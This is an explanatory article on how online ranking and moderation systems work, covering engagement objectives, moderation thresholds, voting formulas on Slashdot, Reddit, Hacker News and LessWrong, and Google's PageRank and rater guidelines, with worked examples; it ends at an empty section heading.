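# What online ranking and moderation systems reward: popularity, relevance, truth, significance and novelty

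## What a ranking system optimises

A ranking system is software that puts items in order before people see them. Search engines rank web pages, social media feeds rank posts, and discussion sites rank comments. They rank items because nobody can read everything. Before Instagram introduced its ranked feed in 2016, its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, according to *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023). Moderation systems remove some items and show others to fewer people.

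To put one item above another, the software needs a number for each. The system's *objective* is the quantity its designers want to make as large as possible. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four levels at which a company can have an objective: the goal for the whole firm, such as daily users or revenue; the goal by which managers judge a team over six to twelve months; the result that decides whether a new feature launches after a test of a week or two; and the formula that orders the posts, which is the only one of the four applied directly to individual posts. Someone who says that a platform "maximises engagement" could mean any of these.

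### From a pool of posts to a screen

In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy compared the feeds of Facebook, Reddit, TikTok, X and YouTube and found much the same mechanisms in all five.

A ranking system first uses a fast, rough step to select candidate posts, because a large platform holds too many to run a heavy statistical model on each one while the user waits. Candidates may come from accounts the user follows, accounts that those accounts interact with, or strangers. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks roughly 10 to 100 candidate short videos.

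The system then predicts signals. A *signal* is anything it can observe or predict about an item, such as a like, a star rating or a survey answer. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the method as predicting from how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions are less impressive than these systems' reputation suggests, since Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them.

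Next comes the sum. The software multiplies each prediction by a *weight* and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Suppose post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while post B has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19, so B ranks higher. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 2, A ranks higher, by 0.12 to 0.10, even though the posts and the user are the same. The formula that X has published is a weighted sum of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform's full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments to the weights.

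Filtering removes posts that break the rules, thins out runs of posts by one author, and *downranks* others, showing them lower or to fewer people without taking them down. The order of these steps varies, and Meta applies some of the checks to Reels before the prediction step. Even modest downranking can greatly reduce a post's reach. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting a user's chance of seeing the post by 10 per cent made almost no difference to its reach, while cutting that chance by 20 per cent reduced its reach tenfold.

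Finally, the system displays the items in order of score, with advertisements inserted among them. People pay more attention to items near the top, so the clicks that engineers collect for the next round of training partly reflect where the system placed each item, and the engineers have to correct for that.

### What people do and what they say they want

*Engagement* is what users do with an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing, or spending time on it. *Engagement-based ranking* orders items by the engagement that a model predicts. A company may want users to be satisfied and still visiting next year, but it can't measure how much a single post contributed to that. It can measure within seconds whether a user clicked on the post. Engagement therefore serves as a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for something the company cannot measure directly. It partly tracks what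 companies want. Platforms that keep some users on a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, find that those users spend less time there and are less likely to keep coming back. But in the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, where most participants came from the platforms, many reported that items with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on their own measures of quality.

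Ranking by engagement uses people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. Economists call the preferences that people's behaviour suggests *revealed preferences*, and the preferences they state when asked *stated preferences*. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with lower-quality news. The researchers chose people with this gap, so the interviews don't measure how common it is.

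Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked timeline would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like these. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the ranked timeline, so by revealed preference they prefer it. Yet users in the audit did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. When Meta asked viewers how well videos matched their interests, it found that its earlier rules for identifying an interest had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that slightly more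 than half of the matches were wrong.

Platforms do ask users what they want, but only a small fraction of users ever see a survey about any given post, and a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a weak correlation, about 0.2, with the real answers. Users can state their preferences more directly through settings that let them ask for more or less of something. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats these settings as the most robust evidence where they exist, though few people use them. Stated preferences are not always high-minded. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms have been disappointed to learn that users feel fairly positive about much of the material the companies consider sensitive, such as nudity and partisan abuse.

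### One set of posts in five orders

Preference, stated or revealed, is still only one family of objectives. An editor or a librarian would sort by other things. Imagine five posts waiting for a woman who cycles to work:

- a video of a dog on a skateboard, with 40,000 likes;
- a false rumour, some weeks old, that the city has banned bicycles, with 9,000;
- a report, from official readings, that the city's reservoir is four-fifths empty, with 2,000;
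- a council notice from this morning that the cycle lane on her route has closed, with 150;
- an amateur's photograph of a beetle that nobody has recorded in the county before, with 30.

*Popularity* is how many people have liked or watched a post. *Relevance* is how well it fits what this reader is looking for or cares about. *Truth* is whether its claims are accurate, *significance* is how much the matter affects people and how many of them, and *novelty* is what the post adds to what others have already posted. One reasonable set of rankings, with 1 at the top, looks like this:

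| Post | Popularity | Relevance | Truth | Significance | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboarding dog | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bicycle ban (false) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty reservoir | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Closed cycle lane | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| New beetle | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Three of the five orderings put the rumour second, because it is popular, it concerns cycling, and a ban would matter a great deal if it existed. A significance score will rank alarming inventions highly unless someone checks posts first. Accuracy works better for removing posts than for choosing among those that remain, because plenty of posts are true but dull, and the dog video contains hardly any factual claims.

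Popularity is the only one of the five that software can simply count. A platform needs proxies or people's judgement to assess the others. *Quality-based ranking* is the general name for ordering items by a judgement of their worth, whoever makes it. Engineers often use "novelty" in another sense. Edelson and colleagues, for instance, use it for posts outside a user's known interests, which a feed includes to discover new interests. The skateboarding dog could be novel to our cyclist by that definition, even if the internet already has many such dogs.

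### Removal has an objective too

Moderation also has an objective, although it can look like a separate task of checking whether a post breaks a rule. The moderator or the classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories) is often unsure, so someone has to decide how much certainty is needed to treat a post as a violation. The aim of that decision is to minimise the total harm from mistakes.

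Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × C_wrong removal. Leaving it up is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_wrong retention. Removal is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × C_wrong removal < p × C_wrong retention

and rearranging gives the rule: remove when

p > C_wrong removal / (C_wrong removal + C_wrong retention).

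If wrongly removing a post is four times as harmful as wrongly leaving it up, the system should remove a post only when the probability that it breaks the rules is above 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A post that is 70 per cent likely to break the rules stays up, because removing it has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, against 0.7 for leaving it. At 90 per cent the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, so the system removes it. If leaving the post up is the more harmful mistake by the same ratio, as one might judge for instructions on self-harm, the threshold falls to 0.2. Two companies could therefore run the same classifier over the same posts and remove very different numbers of them because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

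The rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that eight in ten posts marked 0.8 break the platform's rules. It also treats every post alike, though wrongly keeping a post up presumably does more harm when a million people are about to see it.

Downranking a doubtful post can be better than both removing it and keeping it only if the harm from mistakes is not proportional to reach, for example because an author minds a smaller audience much less than a deletion. If halving a post's reach halves the harm from each kind of mistake, the expected harm from downranking is the average of the expected harms from removing and keeping the post, so it is never lower than the smaller of the two. Platforms may also downrank for the sake of appearances. Cunningham observes that they want to reduce sensitive content but do not want to be seen removing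 it, so they prefer to target it indirectly.

### Why popularity is a weak measure of quality

Popularity is an imperfect measure of quality because people look at what others have chosen when making their own choices. A song that thousands of people chose is therefore not necessarily better than one that nobody chose. Designers are still tempted to use popularity as a substitute for quality because it is easy to count.

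The classic demonstration is Music Lab, a website with 48 songs by obscure bands, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). Its 14,341 visitors, recruited mostly through a site popular with American teenagers, could play songs, rate them from one to five stars and download them. A random fifth of the visitors formed an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero, so each song's popularity developed separately in each world. The independent group's choices served as a measure of quality.

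The team ran the experiment twice. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a small popularity ranking, a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, which show how much variation chance alone would produce. Sorting the list by popularity increased both the inequality and the unpredictability. Salganik and colleagues found that quality still had some effect, since the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom became hits, but a song in the middle could finish almost anywhere.

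"Quality" in this experiment means popularity among people who could not see one another's choices, which is a reasonable measure but not the same as artistic merit. Download counts were also small, averaging about 17 per song per world in the first run and 21 in the second, and at least half of the visitors downloaded nothing. The two runs differed in their participants as well as their layout, with 36 per cent female in the first and 74 per cent in the second. The researchers doubted that this difference mattered much. They expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have critics and advertising.

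Later experiments extend and qualify the result. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a study with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity chart, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Hogg and Lerman varied how they presented science stories to readers and concluded that social influence need not make outcomes unpredictable. Much depends on how the site displays the items, which a designer controls.

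Music Lab was an artificial market, but *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of a single vote on a working news site that resembles Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or no vote from them. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that random assignment is essential because a comment with a high score may simply be a good comment, and only an arbitrary first vote separates the influence of earlier votes from the comment's quality.

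MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to rate it favourably, and that such comments ended with average scores 25 per cent higher. Fake down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but other readers corrected them, and in the long run the two reactions cancelled out. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Taylor adds that the votes did not seem to attract a different sort of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

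It is unclear how far this generalises. The researchers could not name the site for legal reasons, and Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab team, asked whether the positive bias was specific to that site or a feature of social feedback in general. The asymmetry is still a concern for anyone who runs a voting site, because the effect of a bought up-vote lasts while that of a malicious down-vote tends to fade. The formulas that Reddit, Hacker News and others use all start from vote counts of this kind.

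A ranking system can also give people a reason to game it. Suppose that clicks on an article depend on how good it is and on how lurid its headline is. While headlines are all about equally sober, clicks track quality tolerably well. Once clicks bring an audience, writers work on whatever raises them most easily, which is usually the headline. Differences in clicks then mostly reflect differences in headlines, and clicks are no longer a useful proxy for quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It happened on YouTube before 2012, when the site ranked videos by how often people clicked on them and clickbait thumbnails spread. TikTok, which counts watching a video to the end as a strong signal, may be another case. Narayanan suspects that this is why clips of under 15 seconds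 still dominated there after the company had lifted its limit on length.

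## Votes on Slashdot, Reddit, Hacker News and LessWrong

A site that ranks by votes has to decide who may vote, how much each vote counts, how quickly votes lose their effect and whether anyone may overrule them. Four discussion sites decide these things quite differently. Slashdot and Hacker News cover technology news, Reddit hosts communities on nearly every subject, and LessWrong is a forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence.

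### Rationed votes on Slashdot

In 2003 Slashdot's editors chose about two dozen news stories a day, and readers wrote about 250 comments on a typical one. Anyone could comment anonymously, and the site did not delete comments, so it needed another way to hide the worst ones. In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) analysed two months of the site's logs from that summer.

Each Slashdot comment had a score between −1 and +5. Most started at +1, anonymous ones at 0, and comments by users with an especially high reputation, or "karma", could start at +2. From time to time, a user with high karma received five moderation points to use within three days. Each point moved one comment up or down by one, and the moderator had to pick a reason from a list that included "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic" and "Troll". Unlike a user giving likes, a moderator who promoted one comment had one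 point fewer for the others. Slashdot also tied the supply of points to the number of comments, so moderators could never push everything to +5. By default, readers saw only top-level comments scored 1 or higher and replies scored 4 or higher.

Slashdot also had users rate the moderators. These "meta-moderators" saw a comment and the reason a moderator had given, and marked the decision fair or unfair. The site used their answers to decide who should receive points again. Meta-moderators agreed with 92 per cent of the decisions they checked, but only 77 per cent of the negative ones. Lampe and Resnick found that only about 2 per cent of moderators were marked unfair more than half the time. These figures are good evidence that Slashdot's users shared a standard, but weaker evidence that the standard was a good one, because the site gave points to people whom other users already approved of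 and withdrew them from people who disagreed with the majority.

Rationing also meant that only 28 per cent of comments received any rating, and nearly half of those received just one. Half of the comments on a typical story arrived within three hours, but more than 40 per cent of the comments that reached +4 took more than three hours to reach that score. Moderators rated 59 per cent of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion and 7 per cent of those in the last fifth. Late comments may have been worse, but lateness, a low starting score and being a reply each still counted against a comment after Lampe and Resnick controlled for its length, its author's karma and whether the author was anonymous.

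Moderators also often left mistakes uncorrected. When at least two-thirds of the meta-moderators thought a negative rating unfair, another moderator had reversed it in only 40 per cent of cases. One likely reason is that moderators could use the same display settings as everyone else, and those settings hid low-scoring comments.

### Votes against age

A news site has to let new stories displace old ones, so its formula must set votes against time. Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the site's top 60 stories every minute for several days and compared their order with the code that the site had published. The code was mostly accurate:

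score = (points − 1)^0.8 / (hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. The exponent of 0.8 makes each additional vote worth slightly less, so doubling the votes multiplies the score by only 1.74. The exponent of 1.8, named "gravity" in the code, lowers the story's score as it ages.

With no penalties, a Hacker News story with 100 points after 10 hours scores 99^0.8 / 12^1.8, or about 0.45, while one with 20 points after one hour scores 19^0.8 / 3^1.8, or about 1.46. The older story would need about 430 points to match the newer one. A simpler version of the formula omits the 0.8 exponent and gives scores of 1.1 and 2.6, which rank the stories in the same order. An earlier release of the code had no exponent on the votes and a gravity of 1.4, according to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009). The Hacker News FAQ still describes the basic method as dividing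 points by a power of the story's age, but it does not give the power, so these exponents are best treated as historical.

Reddit's older "hot" order made the trade differently. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, takes the formula from the code that Reddit published until 2017. If u is the number of up-votes minus the number of down-votes, then for a post with a positive u

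score = log₁₀(u) − (age in seconds) / 45,000

A post with a negative u gets −log₁₀|u| as its first term, which lowers its rank. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to make up for being 12.5 hours older. A new post with 10 net votes ranks equally with a 12.5-hour-old post with 100 or a 25-hour-old post with 1,000. The first ten votes therefore raise a post as much as the next 90, which gives the few people who look at new posts a lot of influence.

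Reddit's formula gives the two example stories almost the same score, 1.20 for the older, 100-point story and 1.22 for the newer, 20-point one. If nobody votes again, both Reddit scores fall at the same rate, so the order never changes. On Hacker News, the difference in age matters less as both stories get older, so the 100-point story would pass the 20-point one again after about five more hours.

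The hot formula also ignores how divided the votes are. A post with 500 up-votes and 490 down-votes has the same net score as one with 10 up-votes and no down-votes. People who want to find divisive posts can use Reddit's separate "controversial" order.

Reddit has replaced this formula in at least some of its feeds. In 2018 it changed the default order of the Home feed, which collects posts from the communities a user has joined, from "hot" to "best". *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) studies another default feed, r/popular, which is open to people without an account. The r/popular ranking probably combines recency and votes with the rate of new comments and some measures of the quality of the post and its discussion. Outsiders have to infer this because Reddit no longer publishes the code.

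### How far to trust a few votes

Comments need different treatment because readers who open a discussion want the best replies, whether those replies came early or late. But a late comment has had few votes, and these are weak evidence of its quality.

In 2009 Reddit introduced a comment order, also called "best", that uses an interval devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a random sample of the votes that all readers would cast, and works out how low the true share of up-votes could plausibly be. If p is the share of up-votes among n votes, the Wilson lower bound is

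[p + z²/2n − z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z sets the degree of caution and is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For a comment with a single up-vote, p and n are both 1. The top line comes to 1 + 1.92 − 1.92 = 1, the bottom line to 4.84, and the bound is 0.21. Three comments show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Votes | Net votes | Share of up-votes | Wilson lower bound |
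|---|---|---|---|
| 10 up, 1 down | 9 | 91% | 0.62 |
| 60 up, 40 down | 20 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 1 up, 0 down | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |

Sorting by net votes would put the divisive comment first, and sorting by share of upvotes would put the one with a single vote first. The Wilson bound ranks first the comment that nearly everyone liked and enough people voted on. Reddit's later public code used 80 per cent confidence, which raises the three figures to 0.74, 0.54 and 0.38 but does not change the order.

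The bound penalises disagreement. At 95 per cent confidence, a comment with four up-votes and no down-votes scores 0.51, which ranks it above the comment that 60 people liked and 40 did not. This is reasonable if people down-vote a comment because it is poor, but much less so if they do it because they belong to the other party. The calculation also assumes that voters are a random sample and vote independently. Neither assumption holds, as the experiment with fake first votes showed.

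### What a personalised Reddit would promote

Reddit's hot order showed every visitor to a community the same list of posts. Moehring used data from Reddit's largest politics community, where users post and discuss news articles, to simulate what would happen if the site instead showed each user the posts they were most likely to comment on.

To estimate how much position alone affects commenting for the simulation, Moehring compared neighbouring posts whose hot scores were almost equal, so a tiny difference in votes or age decided which came first. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments over the next 20 minutes by 43.6 per cent. Comparing all first-placed posts with all second-placed ones would have given an estimate of about 144 per cent, because posts at the top are also the ones people want to discuss.

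Moehring then modelled the tastes of the community's most active commenters and tried several ways of reordering the top 25 posts at each moment. Moehring measured quality by the publisher's credibility, using scores that combine ratings from six organisations.

| Order of the posts | Comments, compared with Reddit's order | Share of the average user's comments on high-credibility publishers |
|---|---|---|
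| Reddit's hot order | – | 79.0% |
| Random | −11% | 79.0% |
| Most comments, same list for all | +20.8% | 79.9% |
| Most comments, personalised | +22.8% | 79.0% |
| Most comments on credible publishers, personalised | +16.6% | 90.0% |

Within the top 25, Reddit's votes were no better than shuffling at steering people towards credible publishers. Personalising the feed did not change the average credibility of what users saw either, but its effect differed between users. Those who already commented on credible sources mostly saw slightly more of them, while 41.3 per cent of users, mainly those who had commented on less credible publishers, saw a less credible mix, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points.

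A ranking based only on engagement with credible publishers produces 5.0 per cent fewer comments than the personalised feed. A ranking that balances total comments against engagement with credible publishers produces 2.0 per cent fewer, and still raises the average user's share of comments on credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* (Moehring, 2024), a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

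I would not carry the exact percentages over to another platform.

The model covers heavy commenters, rates publishers rather than individual articles, and leaves out how publishers might respond to a new ranking. However, some evidence comes from a real change in June 2018, when Reddit added a News tab to its iPhone and iPad app, with popular posts from a chosen list of communities and no personalisation. *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) found that the tab increased the number of devices used to engage with news, and that the quality of the new engagement was much the same as before.

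### Overruling the votes on Hacker News

Hacker News's guidelines limit submissions to "anything that gratifies one's intellectual curiosity" and exclude most politics, crime, sport and celebrity news. In *What I've Learned from Hacker News*, the site's founder, Graham (2009), explains why voting alone would not achieve this. Readers have to work to decide whether a new theorem deserves a vote. Judging a cartoon takes less effort, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people vote for it without reading it. Graham's "Fluff Principle" is that the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless the site intervenes. This problem differs from herding because it would occur even if nobody could see anyone else's vote.

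Hacker News intervenes a good deal in how stories rank. Stories have no down-vote button, but users can flag them. The FAQ says that rank is also affected by flags, anti-abuse software, a demotion for "overheated" discussions, weights on particular accounts and sites, and moderators' decisions. *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (DeVault, 2017) quotes a moderator who explains that staff lower posts that are "unsubstantive, baity or sensational", usually without taking them off the front page.

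In 2013 Shirriff estimated that about 20 per cent of front-page stories on Hacker News carried a penalty, as did 38 per cent of those on the second page. A common penalty multiplied a story's score by 0.4, equivalent to counting each vote as about 0.3 of a vote. Another applied to stories with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes, on the theory that people were arguing. One story fell from fifth place to 22nd when it received its fortieth comment. Reddit's r/popular, by contrast, appears to rank posts higher when they receive comments at a high rate.

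These corrections are sometimes wrong. Software that looks for organised voting wrongly removed Shirriff's own article on the penalties from the front page when it was heading for fifth place. In 2026 the same kind of software demoted a story connected with Y Combinator's own start-ups, and the moderator who posts as dang reported lifting the penalty. Hacker News users can choose to see posts that software, flags or moderators have killed, and if enough of them vouch for a post, it returns. According to Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News*, moderators also review flags and take flagging privileges away from people who abuse them. Many users objected to a brief trial, described in the same post, in which software killed heavily down-voted comments.

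Penalties can't help good stories that nobody noticed, so since late 2014 Hacker News moderators and a few reviewers have searched old submissions for them and put them in a "second-chance pool". According to dang, software occasionally picks one at random and places it low on the front page by reducing its time decay or adding a few points. It rises if readers vote for it and otherwise drops away. When dang described the pool in *Show HN*, in about 2021, nine of the 30 stories on the front page had come through it. One story that reached first place had failed nearly a dozen times before.

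The moderators had first tried to do this without human judgement, by mixing random new stories into the front page. Dang calls the result "a disaster", because the typical new submission is poor and annoyed readers. Software that favoured obscure sites or original work also let too much through. In dang's view, a program could pick stories for the front page only if it could measure how good an article is, which nobody knew how to do. Hacker News voters therefore choose among stories that a handful of people have partly selected, and the quality of the front page depends on those people's taste.

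### Whose votes count for more

LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members with more karma, which they earn when others vote for what they write. In the site's open-source code, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a member with at least 1,000 karma. Members can also cast a "strong" vote, which is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma and 10 from someone with 25,000. The front page has long ranked posts by their karma divided by a power of their age, much as Hacker News does, and in 2024 the site began to mix in posts that a recommendation model selects for each reader.

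Since 2022, LessWrong readers have been able to cast two separate votes on a comment. One rates whether the comment is worth reading, and it affects the comment's position and the author's karma. The other records agreement or disagreement and affects neither. A careful argument that most readers reject can therefore appear near the top of a discussion with a negative agreement score. On Reddit, a down-vote can mean either that a comment is poor or that the reader disagrees with it. Separate votes resolve this ambiguity if readers keep the two questions apart, but they may not, because people tend to find arguments better when they like the conclusion.

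Critics of weighted voting object that it rewards insiders, because the people who arrived first decide which newcomers gain karma and therefore whose votes will carry more weight later. Suppose 100 new members each give a post 1 point, and 15 veterans each cast a strong vote of 10 against it. The post scores −50, although 87 per cent of the voters liked it. Posts that criticise the community's shared assumptions are the most likely to be voted down in this way, and outsiders may be best placed to write them. Graham encountered a similar problem on Hacker News when he displayed the names of users with the highest average comment scores in orange. The orange names carried no extra votes, but he withdrew the feature because it split a fairly united community into "haves and have-nots".

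Defenders reply that equal votes favour whoever turns up in the greatest numbers, including fake accounts and crowds sent from elsewhere, whereas karma takes time to earn. The scale also flattens quickly, since 25 times as much karma raises a strong vote only from 6 points to 10. And a site that wants to keep an unusual standard has to protect it from newcomers somehow. Hacker News says that users with more karma do not get a higher rank for their posts, but in 2026 it temporarily barred many newcomers from presenting their projects under the "Show HN" label, according to a notice quoted in a thread started by upwindchange, *Can anyone point me to a ShowHN first post policy documentation?*

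The strongest argument for weighting votes by karma is that it makes manipulation harder. The claim that members with high karma are better judges is weaker, because they earned their karma by writing, often over many years, and a popular essayist may vote carelessly. Slashdot did check the votes themselves, though only against other users' opinions. A better test would be to recount old votes at equal weight and see whether the weighted or the equal count better predicted what members still valued later.

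Every December since 2019, LessWrong members have nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from the previous calendar year. Each voter gets 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them: a vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. A voter can therefore give full support to at most 11 posts, and has a reason to give weaker votes to the others. The site then features the top fifty or so. The delay lets the excitement of a post's first week pass and gives some of its predictions time to fail, so voters can consider evidence that wasn't available when the post was published. However, the voters are still LessWrong members, and the results come about a year too late to help anyone decide whether to read a new post.

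## Google Search: relevance and page quality

Web search engines don't have users who vote on pages as Reddit does, so in the late 1990s Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, used links as a substitute. Someone who links to a page usually thinks it worth visiting, so a search engine can count the link as a vote. Their algorithm, PageRank, gives more weight to links from pages that are well linked themselves.

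### PageRank on three pages

Imagine a web of three pages. A cycling club links to a bike shop and to the town council, the shop links only to the council, and the council links only to the club. PageRank starts by giving each page a third of a total score of 1. In every round, each page passes on 85 per cent of its score, split equally among the pages it links to, and the remaining 15 per cent of the total goes in equal parts to all pages. For a web of N pages, the new score of page p is

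PR(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q.

In the first round, the council receives 0.05 as its equal share, 0.85 × 0.333/2 = 0.142 from the club and 0.85 × 0.333 = 0.283 from the shop, for a total of 0.475. The club receives 0.05 + 0.283 = 0.333, and the shop receives 0.05 + 0.142 = 0.192. The next round starts from these scores, which rise and fall before they settle.

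| Page | Links received | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 2 | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.355 | 0.406 | 0.397 |
| Club | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.454 | 0.351 | 0.388 |
| Shop | 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.215 |

The club and the shop each have one incoming link, but the club ends with a score 80 per cent higher. Its link comes from the council, which has the highest score and links only to the club. The shop's link comes from the club, which also links elsewhere, so the shop receives only part of the score that the club passes on.

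Each page's final score is also the share of time a reader would spend on it if they browsed forever, following a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumping to a random page. The jumps give even a page with no incoming links a small score, which makes PageRank open to manipulation. If the shop's owner creates seven pages that link only to the shop, each passes on some of its score, and the shop's score rises from 55 to 76 per cent of the club's. Manipulation on the real web takes far more pages, but they are easy to make.

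### From links to a score for each query

PageRank doesn't depend on what the searcher typed, so Google also needs a measure of relevance. Notes of a call with a Google engineer, published by the U.S. Department of Justice as part of its antitrust case against the company, describe a score for "topicality", or how well a page fits the query. Its basic ingredients are "anchors" (links that point to the page), "body" (the words on it) and clicks. Notes of another call, also published by the Department, describe a separate measure of a page's quality, called Q*, to which PageRank still contributes. Google combines its signals into a single score that orders the list of blue links, and components called "twiddlers" can then rearrange the results.

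The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted an internal description of PageRank as a signal of "distance from a known good source" in its September 2025 ruling on remedies. This measure requires somebody to decide which sources are good, whereas no page in the three-page example began with an advantage. Google has a separate signal for popularity, and two exhibits suggest that it builds this signal from visits recorded by its Chrome browser and the number of links between pages, though the court heard no testimony on the details.

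Google does much of its selection before anyone searches. One exhibit describes Google narrowing about a trillion web links to the 100 billion it processes for possible indexing. Google tries to keep spam out of its index, the database it draws results from, and uses quality and popularity to decide how often to revisit a page. A page missing from the index will probably never appear in results, even if it would have answered the query well.

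### What the raters decide

Google tests whether a change to these systems improves the results by paying people to judge them. Estimates of the number of raters range from over 10,000 (Shepard, *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*) to about 16,000 (TheGuideX, *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026*).

Raters give two scores. Page Quality, from "Lowest" to "Highest", rates the page itself, including the effort put into it and whether its publisher deserves trust. Needs Met, from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets", rates how well the result serves a person who typed a particular query. A careful report about an empty reservoir could score high on Page Quality but low on Needs Met for someone who searched for cycle lane closures. The guidelines set a stricter standard for what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, on which a bad page could harm a reader's health,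 finances or safety.

Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a typical test, in which a rater compares the current system's results for a query with those from a proposed version. The ratings help Google decide whether to adopt the change. They do not move the rated pages up or down, as Google (2023) repeated when it simplified the Needs Met definitions. Cunningham and colleagues place a company's objectives at four levels, and the ratings belong mainly to the level of deciding what to launch.

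Ratings can affect ranking indirectly, through models trained on them, though Google usually says that they don't "directly" influence it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes a ranking model, RankEmbed, that learned from search logs and raters' scores to match queries with pages by meaning, even when they share few words. According to the engineer's notes, Google fits most of its signals by regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best reproduce known answers, using page content, clicks and raters' labels. If raters keep marking down a certain kind of page, a model can learn to rank similar pages lower, including pages that no rater has seen.

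Google has revised the guidelines to address new kinds of spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* describes an update that aligned the two lowest Page Quality grades with Google's spam policies. TheGuideX reports that the 2025 revisions defined generative AI, added three categories of spam and assigned the lowest grade to AI-generated content with no added value. The 182-page version of 11 September 2025 was still the latest in February 2026, according to Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

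In May 2026 Google's John Mueller said that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Both are right, because publishers can learn Google's aims from the guidelines, but not how well its software achieves them. The ratings are also a proxy for relevance and quality, because raters have to guess what the searcher wanted and can often check an author's credentials more easily than the author's claims.

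### Clicks, and what Google said about them

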